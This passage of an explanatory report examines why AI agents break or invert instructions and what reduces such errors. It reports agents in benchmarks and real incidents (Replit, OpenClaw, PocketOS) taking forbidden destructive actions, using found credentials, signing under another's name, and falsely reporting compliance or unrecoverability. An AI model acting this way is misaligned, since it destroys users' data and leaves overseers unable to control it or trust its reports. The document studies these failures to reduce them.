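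Prohibitions are also easier to break than requirements. A model meets the requirement to include an incident number by writing it once, but it breaks the ban on bullet points by using one anywhere in a long summary. If a model had a 2% chance of using a bullet point at each of 20 places in a summary, it would break the rule about a third of the time. This could explain why prohibitions fail more often, but it would explain the decline over time only if later summaries were longer, and Gamage didn't adjust for length.

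### Is the instruction lost or just too weak?

The rules never left the model's context, since even the longest sessions had about 35,000 tokens, well within what these models can process. Gamage suggests that the model attends less to the rules as other text accumulates. The number of tokens predicted failures better than the number of turns did, which fits this explanation. But Gamage couldn't check the explanation directly, because the tests used models through services that don't give access to the models' internal attention.

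Models may also be copying their own earlier replies. If a model uses a bullet point at turn 10, that reply is still in its context at turn 16, and the model may continue the style. Copying would also help it keep following requirements such as including incident numbers, because its earlier replies already contain them. Gamage proposes replacing the earlier replies with ones that follow every rule, then checking whether compliance with the prohibition still declines.

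A third possibility is failed suppression, as when models write a word they were told to avoid. Models have a strong habit of using bullet points, and Mistral broke the rule against them in 27% of its summaries even at turn 5. The word "however" is much easier to avoid, and Mistral consistently followed the rule against it at least 90% of the time. Asking the model to repeat the rules just before it wrote the summary, as Kruthof did in the tests on research proposals, would show whether it could still recall them.

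Gamage argues that rules such as "never reveal a password" have the same structure and might weaken in the same way, but didn't test any security rules. Developers train models to protect passwords but often train them to use bullet points, so a security rule could last much longer than a formatting rule. The 33% is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would break a security rule.

### Agents that know the rule and break it

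Office agents can break a rule just after writing it down. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models tasks in seven fictional organisations, including a payments company, a health system and a university. In each of the 97 scenarios, the user makes a request and leaves, and the agent can't finish the task without breaking a rule. For example, the agent has to release a batch of payments, but one still needs a second signature. It can process the rest and report the problem, or release them all.

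In one version, the user states the rule in the request, while in another it appears only in an internal document that the task points to. The researchers also ran every task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure was an instruction to keep going until the work was done, plus up to six automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early. Each reminder began with a notice that it didn't come from the user.

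A program checked whether the agent had changed the protected item, such as the unsigned payment. The first row of the table gives the researchers' own averages, and the other two rows are averages of their results for each model.

| Models | User stated the rule | The same, under pressure | Rule only in a document | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% | 43.6% |
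| The six that broke document rules often | 9% | 15% | 61% | 80% |
| The six that rarely did | 0.4% | 2% | 3% | 7% |

Hardly any model is close to the overall averages, because the models fall into a group that often broke document rules under pressure and a group that rarely did. The high-rate group consists of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer. The low-rate group consists of models from the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke the rules in 89.7% of its runs under pressure, compared with 1.0% for GLM 5.3. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen 3.8 27B is smaller than several models in the high-rate group.

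Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a formatting rule in Gamage's sessions, but it broke document rules in 66% of runs even without pressure. An agent can therefore retain rules reliably and still break them when they conflict with its task.

The first two columns come closest to measuring the inversion rate, because there the user has forbidden the action. But the user has also asked for a result that requires it, so the agent is choosing between two parts of a contradictory request. In the document version, the agent does what the user literally asked but breaks a rule that the user has no authority to lift. That can be a serious violation without being an inversion. A user who asks for the payments to go out may or may not want them sent unsigned.

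All these tasks also contain a conflict by design, so the rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Lee and colleagues tested no closed commercial models and ran every agent with the same software.

### How much of this was knowing?

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of the organisation's work tools. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read 98 of those violations in detail. In 87 of them (89%), the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting.

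This is good evidence that the models did not misread or lose the instruction, and most of these cases look like overriding. In one, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It first tried to sign under someone else's name, but the software rejected this, so it stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second reminder, it considered an emergency option, noted that this was only for resending a payment the bank had returned, and used it anyway. When the user stated the rule in the request, the same model held back through all six reminders.

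But an agent can know a rule without realizing that an action breaks it. The judge read 178 violations in total, including some that broke rules users had stated. In 37 of the 178, the agent ran the forbidden command as a test or by mistake. In another 29, it misidentified the protected item or included it in a command that covered many items. Some of the 87 agents that wrote the rule down may therefore have broken it by accident. The sample also included only tasks where the agent broke the rule under pressure and followed it otherwise, so the 89% may not hold for other violations.

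The most common justification was the user's goal, which agents cited in 83% of the judged violations. In 20%, the agent assumed that the software would block any action the agent wasn't allowed to take, which is a dangerous assumption if the software accepts every command.

The instruction to finish seems to have been enough to make agents break the rule, and the reminders weren't the main problem. In half of the cases where pressure made the difference, the agent broke the rule before it received a reminder. Agents also rarely took a reminder for the user's permission. The judge found this in 4 of 91 violations in runs that included a reminder. Lee and colleagues point to an incident that OpenAI described in a technical report in August 2026, in which agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up on a task and increasingly turned to forbidden methods when they couldn't solve it.

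### Three accidents

Real accidents rarely have the matched comparisons that make these experiments informative. The table summarises three of the best-known accidents. Fortune (2025) is the main account of the one involving Replit, a service that builds software from a user's descriptions. Willison (2026) is the main account of the one involving OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on a user's own computer. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, is the main account of the one involving PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies.

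| | Replit, July 2025 | OpenClaw, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A "code and action freeze" | "don't action until I tell you to" | No destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asks |
| What the agent did | Deleted a live database | Deleted emails in bulk | Deleted a storage volume that held the live database and its backups |
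| Reported cause | The agent said that it panicked when its queries came back empty | The user said that the agent lost the instruction when it shortened its context | The agent said that it guessed the volume was only for testing |
| Damage | Records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, later recovered | Hundreds of emails | Three months of customer data, reportedly recovered later |

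#### Replit

The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted his database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), the agent later wrote that it had also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

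If the agent knew about the freeze when it deleted the database, it was overriding the instruction. But the accounts don't show that it knew, since it listed the rules only after Lemkin confronted it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which held the live data. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases. So the agent might have thought it was working on a test copy, which would make the deletion partly a plain error.

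In The Register's report, Lemkin's remark that he had told the agent something "eleven times in ALL CAPS" follows a description of the agent filling a database with 4,000 fictional people. People sometimes link the remark to the deletion instead.

#### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It began deleting emails in bulk. She sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone over about two minutes, and when it kept going, she ran to her computer to stop it.

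Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent that is running out of context replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version. She believes her instruction disappeared in the process. Of the three accidents, this is the clearest candidate for a lost instruction, which would explain why the workflow had succeeded on the smaller inbox.

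The explanation leaves at least two gaps. If compaction had removed only "don't action until I tell you to", the agent would still have had a request to *suggest* deletions, so it must also have started treating the suggestions as a job to carry out. Yue had also tried to delete all the standing instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but she told another user that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

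Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent didn't follow her later messages, which were short, recent and unambiguous. It may not have received them until it finished a series of commands, or it may have received them and carried on. The published screenshot shows the messages and the continuing commands, but not what was in the model's context at each moment.

#### PocketOS

The PocketOS agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, it was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data.

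Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping car rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. The lost data was eventually recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*.

The agent wrongly guessed that the storage volume served only the test environment and deleted it without asking. This was unrequested action rather than a misread request, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It also didn't clearly break an explicit prohibition. The rule the agent later quoted covers destructive *git* commands, and deleting a volume isn't one, though most people would understand that the rule's purpose applies to something even more destructive. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) notes that Crane blamed Railway's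 design more than the agent.

Crane also describes a less famous case from December 2025 that looks much more like an inversion. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then immediately ran more commands. Since the agent had acknowledged the instruction, it probably hadn't lost track of it. A member of the Cursor team admitted that the software meant to enforce such limits had a critical bug, so the failure wasn't only in the model.

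### Why a confession is weak evidence

All three agents apologised or admitted fault afterwards. Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", and the PocketOS agent listed the principles it had violated. These statements are weak evidence of what caused the agents' actions.

A model writes its confession after the event, in response to an accusing question. It can use the commands in its context and the rules it was given to write a plausible explanation of why someone would have broken them. It would probably write a similar explanation whether it had overridden a rule, misread it or lost track of it. Models sometimes contradicted their own decisions in the reasoning they gave immediately after answering Elkins and Chun's moral dilemmas, even though they had no accident to explain.

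In its apology, the OpenClaw agent agreed that it had violated Yue's instruction. The instruction may still have been in its context when it acted, or compaction may have removed it and the agent may have learned about it again from her complaint. The admission is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show which is correct.

An agent's report can also be false. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he could. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. Lee and colleagues had a judge examine 178 violations. In 60 of them (34%), the agent's final report falsely claimed that it had followed the rules. The agent disclosed the violation in only 67 (38%), and in most of those it also tried to justify what it had done.

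What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than what it writes afterward, although it may still leave out the real reason. If an agent writes "this needs a second signature" and then releases the payment, it had clearly registered the rule. To classify an accident, an investigator would therefore need the exact text in the model's context when it acted, any reasoning it wrote, and a record of its commands. If the instruction was missing from that text, the agent had lost it. If it was present, the investigator could rerun the same context many times, with and without the instruction, to see whether it changed what the agent did.

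## What lowers the error rate?

The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. Clearer wording can prevent a misreading, but it won't stop an agent that understands a rule and breaks it to finish the task.

| Cause | What may help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Direct wording, reasoning first, questions and restatements | Controlled tests with mixed results; none for restatements |
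| Failed suppression | Naming what should appear instead, checking a draft | A few tests on related tasks |
| Lost instruction | Repeating the rule, keeping sessions short | Mostly advice |
| Overriding | Stating the rule in the request, limits enforced by software | One controlled test of stating the rule; no measured rates for software limits |

Most of the tests measure how often models follow an instruction, which is a broader question than how often they do its opposite.

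### Saying what to do instead

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises users to "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". For example, it suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" (markdown is markup for headings, lists and bold text) with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". OpenAI's help pages give similar advice: "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead." Both companies give examples of the rule but no test results.

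The advice makes sense if prohibitions fail because they name the unwanted thing and offer no alternative. But prohibitions are hard to avoid. Anthropic's own sample prompt for reducing bullet points includes "DO NOT use ordered lists". *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts written into software, found that about 31% of them contained at least one negative instruction.

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested different wordings of a rule requiring agents to put a particular comment in every Python function they added or changed. They added the rule to the instruction files of 86 coding tasks, and each agent tried every task three times with each wording. The table shows how often agents put the comment in all the required functions.

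| Model | "Add the comment…" | The same, with a reason | "If you add or modify a function, add…" | "Never add or modify a function without…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did far worse with the prohibition than with the plain requirement. The gap for Claude Opus 5 could be due to chance. However, the prohibition's "never… without" is a double negative, and the "if" version also lowered compliance although it has no negation. Each style was tested with only one sentence, so the particular sentence, rather than the style, may have lowered compliance. Giving a reason, which Anthropic also recommends, improved compliance for gpt-oss-120b but lowered it by about 22 points for Claude Sonnet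 5.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 100 short questions in an exact number of words. These are the averages for eleven models, using eight words as the example.

| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly eight words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" | 28.9% |
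| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" | 50.1% |

The double negative in the last row did no harm, perhaps because it contains the whole positive instruction. In a follow-up with nine models, the "avoid" wording scored 21 points below the short positive one, but a positive sentence with the number at the end also scored 18 points below the short one, so much of the loss may not be due to negation. When the task was to produce JSON, a strict data format, the "avoid" wording did best, although every wording scored poorly.

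Another test, which required models to use a given word exactly once, comes closer to measuring inversions. Models left the word out of 23% of answers when the instruction was phrased positively and 59% when it was phrased with "avoid". The models may have applied "avoid" to the word itself.

The evidence suggests that models make fewer of these errors when instructions are short and direct and state the desired result early. Positive instructions often have these features, which may partly explain why phrasing instructions positively helps.

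### What positive wording can't express

"Delete the old logs and touch nothing else" has no short positive equivalent. If a disk holds 10,000 files and 40 of them are old logs, a fully positive version would have to list the other 9,960 as files to keep, including ones the user has forgotten about.

"Delete only the old logs" is worded positively but still contains a prohibition, because "only" means "and nothing else". "Work in the logs folder" contains no prohibition, so it doesn't put the rest of the disk off limits. A positive version can also be more specific than the user intends. "Book the 9 a.m. flight" picks one flight for a user who would take any except the one at 6 a.m.

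*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends telling the model what to do when the aim is quality, and what not to do when setting a hard boundary, such as not changing files outside a permitted folder. The advice is sensible, but the tutorial reports no test of it. A user can also combine the two, as in "Delete the old logs. Leave every other file exactly as it is."

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) provides some indirect support for combining them. It tested ways to stop a persona from influencing a model's answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that specified where the persona applied and gave a default for everything else worked in more cases than a prohibition alone.

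### Warnings and reminders

Another approach is to warn the model that its input may contain a "not". In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) asked five older models whether statements from *This is not a Dataset* were true or false, and added one of four short prompts to the question. Two were warnings, such as "Pay attention to any negation", followed by a list of negative words. The other two gave the model a persona, such as "an expert in analysing negations in sentences".

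| Model | Plain question | Best of the four prompts | Worst of the four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 2B | 57.77% | 60.94% | 59.21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.87% | 68.55% | 64.38% |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 53.61% | 53.01% | 50.01% |
| FLAN-T5 Base | 50.75% | 51.19% | 50.25% |
| GPT-2 Large | 50.04% | 50.20% | 49.70% |

The largest overall gain was 3.17 points, for Granite with a warning. Both personas lowered the score of Qwen2.5, the strongest model.

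The most striking result was also for Granite, a gain of 25.14 points on "distractor" items, from 7.22% to 32.36%. This is probably weak evidence about negation. The paper's example of a distractor, "A use may be a document in certain contexts", contains no "not". It is a true sentence made false by replacing "study" with "use". The warning that produced the gain didn't mention distractors either, and Granite may simply have become more likely to answer "false". FLAN-T5 scored 90% on these items with the plain question but only 51% overall, a pattern that a model could produce by nearly always answering "false".

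The sources on lost instructions mostly offer advice. Anthropic's *best practices* for its coding agent, Claude Code, warns that performance gets worse as the context fills up, and its prompting guide suggests putting reminders into very long conversations. Repeating a rule can't do much to stop an agent from overriding it, because the agent already has the rule. Where the rule appears may matter more. Lee and colleagues found that office agents broke rules much less often when the user stated them in the request than when they appeared only in a document.

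### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning helps with some kinds of wording and hurts with others. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was less affected by the wording of moral dilemmas, but prompting models to reason barely improved average scores on implied meaning in *PILAPS*. *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that dozens of earlier models had trouble reasoning when a word such as "plausible" was changed to "implausible".

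*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. All but one of the models followed fewer rules when told to reason step by step. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

The researchers read the answers to find out why. Reasoning helped with formatting and with rules that go against a model's habits, such as leaving off the final punctuation mark. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. For example, some models added English text to an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language. The models also attended less to the wording of the rules after they had reasoned.

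Having the model check and revise its draft had mixed results. On IFEval, this raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 85.2% without reasoning to 88.3%, but lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 86.9% to 81.7%. On a test with more complicated instructions, it lowered most models' scores. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less.

Reasoning can also make a model too literal. "Some of the tests failed" usually implies that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied only how much each model reasoned. More reasoning made 30 of 40 open models less likely to take "some" to mean "not all", or "or" to mean "not both". GPT-5 took "some" to mean "not all" about 21 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort, while DeepSeek-V4 did so more often when it reasoned more.

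The researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and asked for an answer. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" in 36% of cases before reasoning, 52% after a little reasoning and 1% at the end. The reasoning seems to have first moved the model toward the everyday meaning and then away from it. An agent told "You can delete some of the old logs" might similarly treat this as permission to delete them all.

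By contrast, reasoning raised the same model's accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points. This makes sense because the model must infer what "I have to work" means from the situation, whereas analyzing "some" logically gives a meaning other than the one people usually intend.

Developers can also retrain a model. Yoon and colleagues did this by requiring its answer to change more when the input was negated, and NegaAlign applies retraining to robots. *Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) reports an 11.12% improvement in accuracy on implied meaning after training models on written explanations of why an interpretation was right or wrong.

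### Asking before acting

Asking the user questions helps greatly when a request leaves something out. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork. Each began with an incomplete request for new software. The agent could question a simulated client, but then had to finish the job without further help. The table shows how often the software passed every test.

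| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These gains come from filling in missing information, so they don't show how often a question would correct an instruction the agent had read as its opposite. An agent that has misread a "not" may treat the request as clear and not ask a question. Agents can also get a requirement wrong after it has been explained. Across the nine models in the full test, agents later gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

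Questions also interrupt the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levels off or falls as agents ask more questions. Choosing when to ask is hard. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary questions, while one method that compares several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to ask questions did so for 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was needed 84% of the time.

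### A restatement that catches the error

The agent can also restate what it is about to do and wait for confirmation, which doesn't require it to notice that anything is unclear. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, describes reading back codes, dates and amounts as standard practice. No published study seems to have measured how much restating a request reduces inversions.

Suppose a user needs the logs from the first half of the year for an audit and writes, "Clear out the logs folder, but not the ones from before July." The folder has 212 files from before July and 88 newer ones. The agent misses the "not" and prepares to delete the 212 older files.

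If an agent that has misread the request only echoes it ("I'll clear out the logs folder, but not the ones from before July. OK?"), the user will say yes and lose the files they wanted to keep. A useful restatement describes the result: "I will delete 212 files dated January to June and keep 88 files dated July or later. Delete the 212 files?" The user can see that the dates are reversed and reply, "No, delete the 88 newer files and keep the rest." The agent then restates the corrected plan before deleting anything.

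The safest method is to have ordinary software list the files in the command the agent is about to run, because that list shows what will happen. Kruthof found that a model can repeat a rule accurately and still break it.

The cost depends on how rare the errors are. If a share *p* of commands is inverted and users catch a share *c* of those when they see the restatement, the number of confirmations needed to prevent one inversion is

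1 / (*pc*).

If one deletion command in 200 is inverted and users catch 80% of those, preventing one inversion takes 250 confirmations. Many people would stop reading them long before then, which would lower *c*. Restatements, like questions about possible sarcasm, are therefore best saved for actions that are hard to undo.

Checking only at the end is less disruptive but can be too late. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a study of eight people, who checked the result in all 40 trials and then looked for the source of an error in 35 of them. Some overlooked the original mistake because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself.

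### Limits outside the model

Read-only access, backups and approval steps limit the damage when a model misunderstands a request, but they don't make misunderstandings less likely. They work the same way whatever the cause.

With *read-only access*, an agent can open files but not change or delete them. The operating system or database blocks a deletion whether the agent misread the request, lost track of the rule or decided to ignore it. The limit has to cover every login the agent can reach, including any left in unrelated files, as one was at PocketOS. Blocking one route may not be enough, because an agent may find another, as one did in tests by Lee and colleagues.

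*Backups* let the user restore what the agent destroyed, apart from any work done since the last copy. They need to be stored where the agent can't delete them, which PocketOS's newer backups were not. Backups can't reverse actions such as sending an email or, for a robot, handing someone a knife.

An *approval step* is software that holds a risky command until a person approves it. Summer Yue told OpenClaw to wait for her approval, but her instruction was only text that the agent could lose or ignore. A program that holds every deletion doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. The program can still have bugs, as Cursor's did, and it slows down work that the user wanted to leave running.

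Without an approval step, the user has to watch the agent to catch its mistakes. In one session in *SWE-chat*, a user asked an agent to update a README, the file that describes a project, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

None of these limits help with omissions. An agent that misses a hint to delete the logs never triggers an approval step, and read-only access would prevent it from deleting them even if it had understood. They also don't prevent wrong answers in text. If someone asks which medicines are *not* safe to take during pregnancy and the model lists the safe ones, there is no file change for the software to block or undo.
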